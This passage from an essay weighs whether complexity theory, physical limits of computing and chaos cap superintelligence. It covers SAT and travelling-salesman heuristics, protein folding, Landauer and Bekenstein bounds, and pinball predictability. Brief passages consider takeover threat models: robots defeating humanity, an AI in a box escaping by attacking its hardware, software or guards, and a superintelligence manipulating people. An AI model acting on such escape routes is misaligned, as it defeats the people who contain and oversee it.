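8. So intelligent AIs will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts the logic but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. The seventh step is also doubtful, because a million small effects can add up to a large one.

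### Whether real tasks are worst cases

A problem is NP-hard because of its hardest instances, but an agent only has to deal with the instances it meets. Gwern gives the example of a program by Jussi Rintanen that turns planning problems into satisfiability puzzles. One puzzle, from a satellite-planning test, had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. For a worst-case 3-SAT puzzle with that many variables, the best guaranteed upper limit on the number of steps still has more than two million digits, because the algorithms of October 2026 are faster only on far larger puzzles.

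Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and some much smaller puzzles are too hard for the same kind of program. A child can tell by counting that 101 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only 100 holes. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that, for the style of reasoning behind most satisfiability programs, the number of steps needed to establish this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Haken's theorem is a limit on one method, and an agent clever enough to use another, such as counting, can avoid it.

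Gwern quotes the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that people working on computationally hard mathematics need never fear running out of work. Myhrvold contrasted this work with chess and Go, at which computers already excelled. But those games are hard in the same sense. Chess generalized to boards of any size provably takes exponential time, yet programs still beat every grandmaster on the standard board. AI systems have since proved many of the theorems that Myhrvold's argument would have left to people.

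### Whether answers have to be exact

Adams's first example is the travelling salesman problem. Naam also uses it, calling it exponential "at least to find an exact solution". With 85,900 stops, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. In 2006 William Cook and his colleagues nevertheless found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. In 2025 Cook's team did the same for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, using distances along real streets and paths.

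The team used a heuristic instead of checking every route. It starts with a reasonable route and repeatedly replaces a few of its links with shorter ones. A separate calculation solves an easier problem with relaxed rules, which might, for instance, allow half of one link and half of another. Every real route also satisfies the relaxed rules, so the shortest real route can't be shorter than the relaxed solution. The team then adds rules that exclude impossible solutions but no real routes, which raises this minimum. If the minimum reaches the length of the heuristic's route, that route is the shortest possible.

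Even when the two numbers don't meet, the gap between them is the most a better route could save. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that is less than five kilometres. Keld Helsgaun has since shortened the route only very slightly. Finding the shortest route might take an enormous amount of extra computing, but a delivery company would hardly notice the difference.

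Protein folding was another of Naam's examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the problem is to predict the shape from the chain. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about $10^{300}$ shapes. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about $10^{288}$ seconds to try them all.

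A theorem also made the problem look hopeless. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton studied a simplified model in which the chain lies on a three-dimensional grid and each amino acid either repels water or doesn't. The best shape has the most pairs of water-repelling amino acids next to each other. They proved that finding this shape is NP-hard.

AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes to within the width of an atom in a 2020 competition, and the organisers declared the problem solved. The program had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, which often took years for a single protein. Google DeepMind later used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

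This doesn't contradict Berger and Leighton, whose theorem covers every possible chain in their model. Natural proteins are not a random selection of chains. They fold by themselves, often within milliseconds, and a chain that needed an exponential search to find its shape would be of little use to a cell. Hassabis infers that something about the energies of the different shapes must guide the protein towards the right one. AlphaFold could learn such regularities from examples. It also only had to find a shape close enough to be useful to biologists, not the exact minimum.

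An agent can sometimes avoid a hard problem by changing the task. Gwern mentions warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way around. Their owners put barcodes on the floor so the robots always know where they are.

### Speed, hardware and copies

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, including the speed of the computer, which is one of the main differences between machines and people. Suppose a task of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, a person does one step per second, and a computer does a trillion. In an eight-hour day, the person can finish a task of size 14 and the computer one of size 54.

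The third premise fits some comparisons. Making a computer a million times faster would raise the problem size it can handle only from 54 to 74, so two very fast machines might differ little on a task like this. But at the growth rate in Naam's example, $n^2$, the same increase in speed would let the computer handle a problem 1,000 times as large.

Naam's calculation also leaves out most ways of getting more hardware. His second post includes hardware the AI designs for itself, but not general improvements in computers. Gwern says the assumption of fixed resources might suit an AI confined to a single computer, but a capable agent would normally try to get more. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's point that robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

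More computers can also mean more agents. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely. He imagines an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 12 hours to train and test, one round of improvements takes 1.4 years. But if computers get 100 times more powerful each decade, the same AI will need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. The result could be a population of such AIs, or one that thinks 10,000 times faster, without any progress on hard problems. Hertling compares this to chess, where there may be a few thousand very strong human players but many millions of computers that can run the best programs.

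### Whether small advantages have small effects

Gwern's example of a small advantage also comes from chess. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, and the best program in 2016 had a rating of about 3358. The usual formula gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning, the program would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Carlsen's chance of winning falls from about 1 in 17 in a single game to about 1 in 500 in the match.

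The same thing happens in any long task where a single mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps as one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. But over 100 steps, the first would finish without a mistake in 37% of its attempts and the second in 90%.

Gwern also compares animals by their number of neurons. A house mouse has about 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. The cat has about eleven times as many neurons as the mouse but doesn't seem eleven times better at catching mice, so the returns to extra neurons probably diminish. Humans have 113 times as many as cats, and have been to the Moon and driven many other species to extinction. Someone who looked only at the diminishing returns between mouse and cat wouldn't have predicted this. The comparison is rough, since human achievements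 also depend on language, hands and large societies, but it counts against the assumption that diminishing returns must lead to small effects.

Some advantages have only small effects. A perfect tic-tac-toe player does no better than a careful adult, and a delivery company with the perfect world tour would save at most 0.0474% of the distance. We have to look at each task to find out how much difference an advantage makes.

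### Problems that defeat heuristics too

Walsh anticipated much of this when he wrote that heuristics have limits too. He doesn't cite a theorem, but several support his claim.

One result concerns 3-SAT puzzles in which every clause involves exactly three different variables. If you set each variable by tossing a coin, each clause has eight equally likely outcomes and fails in only one, so on average you satisfy 7/8 of the clauses, or 87.5%. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time program can guarantee even slightly more than this, such as 87.6%, on every puzzle that has a setting satisfying all its clauses.

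The travelling salesman problem has a similar limit if the distances can be any numbers. The proof for a guarantee of at most ten times the shortest length is short enough to give in full.

1. Take a network of 100 towns, and ask whether you can visit every town once and return to the start using only existing roads. This question is NP-complete for networks in general.
2. Make a travelling salesman problem in which two towns are 1 kilometre apart if a road joins them directly and 1,001 kilometres apart otherwise.
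3. If the round trip exists, its length is 100 kilometres. A program that always comes within ten times the best length must then find a route of at most 1,000 kilometres, which can't include any of the missing roads.
4. If the round trip doesn't exist, every route includes a missing road and is longer than 1,000 kilometres.
5. So the program's answer settles the question in step 1. The same construction works for any number of towns, so a fast program with this guarantee would make P equal to NP.

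The trick needs distances that no real map has, such as two towns 1,001 kilometres apart that are each 1 kilometre from a third. If going through a third town never shortens a journey, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest possible. On real maps, heuristics do far better than that guarantee, as the world tour shows.

These theorems show that some problems are hard even to approximate, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture added more such problems. But these results too are about the worst case, and they depend on P and NP being different. They also apply to people as much as to machines, so they can't keep machines near our level unless we are already near the limit. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that we are, though he also sees little reason to think the limits are necessarily far beyond us.

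Adams's example of cryptography is harder to get around, because cryptographers try to make almost every instance hard. For example, some functions quickly turn any file into a string of 256 bits, but finding a file that produces the string, given only the string, seems to require blind guessing. There are about $10^{77}$ possible strings, and a machine that had made a billion billion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have made only about $4 \times 10^{35}$ guesses. Changing one character of a file produces a string that looks unrelated to the old one, so a heuristic can't use near misses to guide its search.

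NP-hardness alone doesn't give this kind of protection. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on a version of the bag-filling problem, Adams's third example. The problem is NP-complete, but the instances their system produced had a hidden structure, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to break the system. The security of today's systems also rests on assumptions, because nobody has proved that any function is easy to compute and hard to reverse in nearly every case. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Aaronson is nearly certain that AI companies can already break some encryption, which is a reason for caution about particular systems, though not about all of them.

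An attacker can get around even an unbreakable code by targeting what it doesn't protect. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, got around encryption by tapping cables, stealing keys and tampering with computers in the mail, none of which required solving a hard mathematical problem. An AI inside one of Adams's boxes would have similar options, so the strength of the box would depend on its hardware, its software and the people who guard it.

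### A claimed proof about learning from data

The arguments so far are about solving problems, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make one about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that engineers can't create human-like intelligence in any feasible amount of time by having machines learn from data.

In the thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each item of data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, a random choice would be right 1% of the time, so the program only has to do somewhat better than that. The learning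 method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. You can sample as many strings as you like, each labelled 0 or 1. You know that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to find out which.

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
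2. Give it the labelled strings in place of situations and human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no such program.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, although it is NP-hard. So if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, the learning method can't exist.

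Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind. They predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing large differences between the two, however much the systems improve.

The argument depends on its second step, which assumes that the learning method works on any data a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is a particular kind of data. Someone's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes people see have the structure of natural images. A method could exploit these regularities and still fail on Hirahara's strings.

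To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof works just as well and implies that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability puzzle hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, without checking whether that puzzle is one of the easy ones.

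Guerzhoy doesn't think the proof is easy to repair, because someone would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that no method suited to it could learn it. One could look for parts of human behaviour that are impossible to learn, such as encrypting messages with a secret random key that is not in the data. No program can learn to predict the result, but few people would regard this as a failure of intelligence. Guerzhoy also says he hasn't proved the opposite claim, that learning human-like intelligence is feasible.

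I think his objection succeeds. Existing language models also make the theorem's intended conclusion hard to believe, because its standard for success is so low. A random string of 100 letters is almost never a sentence a person might write, but language models produce such sentences nearly every time. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that they allow for success in simple situations and that the computation required explodes only as situations become more complex. But their theorem doesn't establish how complex a situation must be for that to happen, so it can't show that the limit lies below human level. The theorem also concerns imitation of people, and a machine could be far better than us at mathematics without resembling us.

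### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view. At the end of his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he proposed that any pattern that nature contains or can generate "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. In 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* reported him as saying that classical computers could still advance knowledge a great deal despite the rise of quantum computing.

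Hassabis's model for this is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, a game with about $10^{170}$ possible positions. The developers used a huge amount of computing to train a neural network to recognise promising moves. During a game, the network directed the search, so the program had to examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. He thinks AlphaFold and many other systems work in essentially the same way.

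In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he explained why he expects this to work widely. He said most things in nature, such as the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain or the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that developed and survived over time. He thinks this suggests there is some pattern for a neural network to learn. The argument is plausible for proteins, since a chain that doesn't fold reliably is unlikely to survive natural selection, but it is weaker for things that nothing has selected or stabilised.

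As he worded it, the conjecture is probably too broad. Computers are part of nature, and they generate encrypted messages. These messages contain a pattern, because anyone with the key can read them, but no efficient algorithm can discover it if the encryption is secure. The Quantum Frontiers post *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about quantum systems. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. If an ordinary learning algorithm could predict everything a quantum computer does, ordinary computers could also factor large numbers quickly, which most experts doubt is possible. But the post's example is a heavily engineered system, so it doesn't tell us much about cells or proteins.

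Hassabis said that if classical computers could model certain quantum systems, that might have consequences for whether P equals NP. But nobody has shown that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly, so simulating them on classical computers wouldn't be enough to settle the question.

A narrower conjecture, about systems that evolved or settled into a stable form, would avoid these counterexamples. It would also fit Fortnow's claim in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI and other advances in computing have given us most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP, while our codes remain unbroken.

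## How far physics lets computing go

Computability and complexity limits concern how many steps a task takes. Physics determines how many steps a machine can take per second, and how much energy, memory and space it needs for them. The best-known physical limits are Landauer's on energy, Bremermann's on speed and Bekenstein's on memory, along with the delay that comes from the speed of light.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

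In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for one bit is

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant (about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $\ln 2$ is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. For a whole terabyte, *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?* (2016) gives a figure of only 24 billionths of a joule.

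The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains where the heat comes from. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it started as 0 or 1, so the difference between those starting states must survive somewhere else. It may survive in another part of the memory, in which case the computer has only moved the bit, or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

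Landauer's formula assumes that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that nothing else in the computer records its value. Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, but on a warm planet a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as it saves. In 2012 a French and German team tested the bound with a tiny glass bead whose position stored one bit. As they slowed the erasure, the heat released came closer to Landauer's minimum.

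A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At room temperature, that much power allows at most $20 / (2.9 \times 10^{-21})$, or about $7 \times 10^{21}$, erasures per second.

### Speed, memory and distance

Bremermann's limit says that a machine of mass $m$ can process at most

$$\frac{mc^2}{h}$$

bits per second, where $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$. You can get the formula by supposing that all of the machine's mass is available as energy, $E = mc^2$, and that Planck's formula $E = hf$ turns this energy into a number of bits per second. Lloyd reports that other physicists have criticised Bremermann's reasoning, partly for misinterpreting the uncertainty principle.

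A theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin provides a firmer basis. A quantum system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy needs at least $h/4E$ seconds to reach a state that can always be distinguished by measurement from the old one. If every operation is a change of this kind, a computer can perform at most $4E/h$ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure if all the mass counts as energy. The limit depends on this assumption about operations. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described theoretical quantum computers that run faster than this for their energy. He argued that a speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast it can send it.

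The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, limits how many bits $I$ fit inside a sphere of radius $R$ that contains total energy $E$:

$$I \leq \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

Here $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Bekenstein argued that if an object held more, dropping it into a black hole would break the second law of thermodynamics. His argument assumes that this law also covers black holes. Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound in 2008 for quantum fields without gravity.

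The light delay follows from relativity alone. A signal takes at least $d/c$ to travel a distance $d$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Light would take about 43 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and about 100,000 years to cross one the size of our galaxy. A galaxy-sized machine could work on many things at once, but its far ends could exchange only a few messages in the time our species has existed.

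### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated what these limits would allow for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were converted to energy for computing, it could perform $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components wouldn't raise the total rate, because each would run more slowly.

He estimated its memory at about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits by treating the contents as pure radiation. That is far below the Bekenstein bound, which only a black hole reaches. Squeezed into a black hole, the kilogram would hold about $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or roughly five petabytes, and would evaporate in about $10^{-19}$ seconds.

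Nobody could build even the one-litre version with known technology. To use all its energy, the computer would have to turn its own matter into radiation at about 590 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Its builders would have to contain this radiation and control it precisely enough to compute. They would also have to correct errors, which means erasing information and removing the resulting heat. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, Lloyd's machine would have to take in and give off about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

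Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about $10^{40}$ operations per second without exploding. But getting data in and out would be slow. Reading a memory of $10^{23}$ bits one bit at a time, at a trillion bits per second, would take more than 3,000 years.

### Brains and chips

Real computers are nowhere near these limits. AI chips are commonly measured in floating point operations, each a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in a form of scientific notation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the best chips at about $10^{13}$ such operations per joule. It also estimates that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, since two numbers go in, only one comes out, and some intermediate results have to be cleared. At Landauer's minimum,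 a joule would then be enough for about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 3.5 million times as many as today.

Chips of the present kind can't get that far. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all processors, and estimated that it could reach about $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Their estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, but the reasons for a limit of this sort are clear:

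- A transistor that switched at exactly Landauer's minimum would make too many mistakes. Reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and even a very simple multiplier switches about 30 transistors per operation.
- Wires need charging. With the paper's figures for wires and voltage, charging one millimetre takes about 15 million times Landauer's minimum. Making the transistors smaller hardly changes this.
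- Transistors leak a little current even when they are idle.

These limits are specific to one technology and are not laws of nature. A new kind of computer could avoid them, but it would still be subject to Landauer's bound.

Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates how much computing would be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. He considers anything from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second plausible, and thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not to be enough. The table uses $10^{15}$.

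| System | Operations per joule | Operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip in 2025 | $10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Human brain | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Best possible CMOS chip | $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ | $9 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Landauer's bound, at ten erasures per operation | $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ | $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

On these figures the brain is five times as efficient as a 2025 chip. But at the low end of Carlsmith's range the chip is 20 times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end the brain is 500 times as efficient as the chip. The comparison also overstates chips' efficiency in practice, because they rarely run at full speed when they have to wait for data from memory.

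Carlsmith's figures can't show how close the brain is to Landauer's minimum, although the table seems to put it hundreds of thousands of times higher. He estimated the arithmetic that a computer would need, not the number of bits that a brain erases. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell stresses that a computer must also spend energy to protect its bits from random noise. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects his analysis of the brain's energy use.

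### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s John von Neumann suggested that every logical step must dissipate at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy. According to Lloyd, this was wrong. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so you can always work out the input from the output, and no information has to be lost. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It loses information because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0.

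In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation with steps that it can undo. It works like this:

1. Run the calculation and keep a record of every step.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which clears the record without erasing anything.

A chess program might examine a billion positions before it chooses a move. The move itself takes only 12 bits to record, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square it goes to (ignoring the choice of piece when a pawn promotes). If the program computes reversibly, Landauer's bound applies only when it erases those 12 bits to make room for the next move.

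Reversible computing therefore removes Landauer's bound as a limit on the number of steps, but the computer needs memory for the record and time to run backwards. It must also still erase any errors. In electronic circuits, the energy loss shrinks only as the circuit runs more slowly, so a fast reversible machine would need far more hardware. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than ordinary ones, but Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because chips would need a substantial redesign to use them. The limits on memory and signal speed also apply to reversible machines.

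### Energy per unit of intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect Landauer's bound directly to intelligence. He gives a system a score $I$ by adding up its results on a set of tasks, with more weight for harder ones. He then assumes that $I \leq \alpha N$, where $N$ is the number of irreversible operations and $\alpha$ is the most score that the system can get from each. If the system runs for $\tau$ seconds and uses $F$ times Landauer's minimum energy, its power per unit of intelligence is at least

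$$\frac{F k_B T \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}$$

If each point takes at least $10^{18}$ erasures, a system that scores 100 points in one second needs at least $10^{20}$, which require 0.29 watts at Landauer's minimum. A chip that uses 3.5 million times that minimum would need about a megawatt.

The formula follows from the assumption, but the assumption is open to doubt. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memories, which are irreversible operations. Bennett's method suggests that a planner could do most of this reversibly, and Perrier says it is unclear how far his approach generalises. Nobody knows how large $\alpha$ can be, and better software raises it. So even if the assumption is right, a fixed supply of energy doesn't correspond to any known level of intelligence.

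*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) considers how much energy a system can save by knowing something about its tasks. In the paper's model, the system searches for a solution method by brute force, and each bit of the method's description that it doesn't already know doubles the work. If it has 20 relevant bits built in, it can work up to about a million times faster, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. Storing those bits also takes energy, so the system has to use them often enough to save more than it spent. If learning them takes $10^{15}$ erasures and each task then needs $10^9$ fewer, the savings equal the initial erasures after a million tasks. A table of memorised answers doesn't count as this kind of knowledge, since it doesn't help with new tasks.

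### Why speed is not the same as intelligence

*On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, by Yampolskiy, argues that physical limits on computing also limit intelligence. More complex systems need more parts and so more matter, which makes the matter in the universe "a definite theoretical upper limit on achievable intelligence", although he says we are obviously far from it. He is right that limited resources impose a ceiling, but we can't tell from the number of operations physics allows how good the best program is.

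A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Earth formed, would have processed about $10^{92}$ bits, which isn't enough to try every setting of a satisfiability puzzle with 310 variables. Yet Rintanen's planning program solved a puzzle with millions of variables in seconds, because that puzzle had a structure it could exploit. Genewein and colleagues say that in AI generally, simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

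Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence. If an agent and its whole environment run twice as fast, the agent behaves exactly as before, and nobody could notice the change without an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations, which should improve its decisions. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to what it can do with a fixed amount of information. A doctor who thought 1,000 times faster would experience a one-day wait for a blood test as nearly three years. She could reread the patient's notes many times, but she would eventually stop learning from them and would still have to wait for the test.

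More computing time doesn't improve every program. A perfect tic-tac-toe program plays the same moves on a computer a trillion times as fast. Hutter says many AI algorithms improve with more computing, but that in complicated situations, especially ones that involve learning, they level off before reaching the best possible result.

Speed still matters a great deal in practice, and Hutter accepts that a faster agent makes more intelligent decisions per unit of real time. He concludes only that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly. Ord draws a similar distinction in recent models of an intelligence explosion. Many of them model growth in how much AI labour a given amount of computing can provide, which he calls an "efficiency explosion", rather than growth in intelligence itself. He thinks they may still give a lower bound on what could happen.

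Hutter doubts that people are already near the top of the scale of intelligence. If they were, he says, machines could differ from us only in their speed and the information they had, so we could record a society of fast machines and follow the recording in slow motion. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and a dog wouldn't understand a game of chess any better if the players slowed down.

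## Prediction under chaos and missing information

Extra thinking time helps only while there is more to learn from the available information. Sometimes nobody has measured the facts that matter. In chaotic systems, even very good measurements eventually lose their predictive value.

### How errors grow

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, gives an example in which a number starts at 0.5 and is replaced every second by its square minus 1.9. The next values are −1.65, about 0.82 and about −1.22, and the numbers keep jumping around between −2 and 2 without settling into a pattern. If the true starting value is 0.5000000001, the two sequences stay close for about 44 seconds and then become unrelated.

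The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such errors grow on average. An initial error δ becomes about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time t, as long as it is still small, and a positive λ is the mark of chaos. Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ. That happens at the time T for which

$$\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$$

Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

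$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

An error doubles in (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction horizon by (ln 1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. This is only about ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

In the calculator example, the error doubles about every 1.25 seconds. If the initial error is the size of an atom, the prediction horizon is 49 seconds. Making that error a million times smaller extends the horizon to 74 seconds. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* infers from this that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

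The formula alone doesn't support that, because λ differs enormously from one system to another. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five million years. Measuring those positions a thousand times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by about 35 million years. A short lead can also be valuable. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes that a machine that could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

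### A ceiling on pinball

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling even for an agent with unlimited computing power. They say that approximate data about a chaotic system don't give approximate predictions for long, even if exact data would give exact ones. All real data are approximate, because instruments have finite precision and heat and quantum effects add noise. Heninger and Johnson are responding to Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intellect that knew every force and position in nature could calculate the whole future.

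Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a ball bouncing without friction between three discs on a flat table. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the discs stand at least L = 5 centimetres apart.

1. Imagine two balls that head for the same disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance δ apart. Because the disc is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least δ/R.
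2. A ball leaves a disc at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference. The new paths diverge by an angle of at least 2δ/R.
3. By the time the balls have travelled the distance L to the next disc, they are at least 2Lδ/R apart. With these measurements, that is 5δ.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game beyond that point.

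Heninger takes the width of an atom as the finest possible precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle allows finer precision for something as heavy as a pinball. If an 80-gram ball moves at a metre per second, its position can be specified to within roughly $10^{-17}$ metres before the uncertainty in its speed spoils the prediction of the next bounce. This ten-millionfold improvement would raise the limit only from 12 bounces to about 22, so his conclusion still holds.

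Heninger and Johnson accept that some features of a chaotic system can be predicted. Someone who can't say where the ball will be after 30 bounces may still be able to work out how often it hits each disc. In more complicated systems, even those frequencies can change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is like this, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over long periods. The evidence for this is thin. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is not known whether a whole brain amplifies atomic noise into different decisions.

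### Controlling what nobody can predict

Some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that this undermines the argument. Heninger had shown that a simplified table with no player is unpredictable, which doesn't establish a ceiling on how well anyone can play.

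The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same argument would apply to people. If chaos is common and plans depend on prediction, then people shouldn't be able to achieve much either. Humans have got as far as they have by finding regularities in the world, and the essay argues that there is no principled reason to assume few are left. It also points out that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough holds it upright, even if nobody knows exactly where the rods are.

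Suppose a more powerful pinball player can see the ball after every bounce and nudge it. The error grows fivefold between nudges, so to keep the ball within a millimetre of its planned path, the player has to correct it to within a fifth of a millimetre each time. The player can keep this up indefinitely without atomic precision.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, since a small push now has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA used small thruster firings and repeated passes of the Moon to send ISEE-3, a satellite studying the solar wind, to a comet.

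This reply is limited because control requires continuing access to the system, sensors, quick reactions and a strong enough push, and no one can push a hurricane hard enough to steer it. An agent that can act may still be able to reduce the damage without predicting when the next storm will come, for example by building a sea wall. An agent that can only forecast stays under the ceiling that Heninger describes.

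### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured chaotic system. Meteorologists often credit Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, with showing that nobody can forecast it more than about two weeks ahead. *Lorenz’s View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) instead traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Lorenz's 1963 model implied limits, but he later said that it "didn't tell you whether they were a week or year or what".

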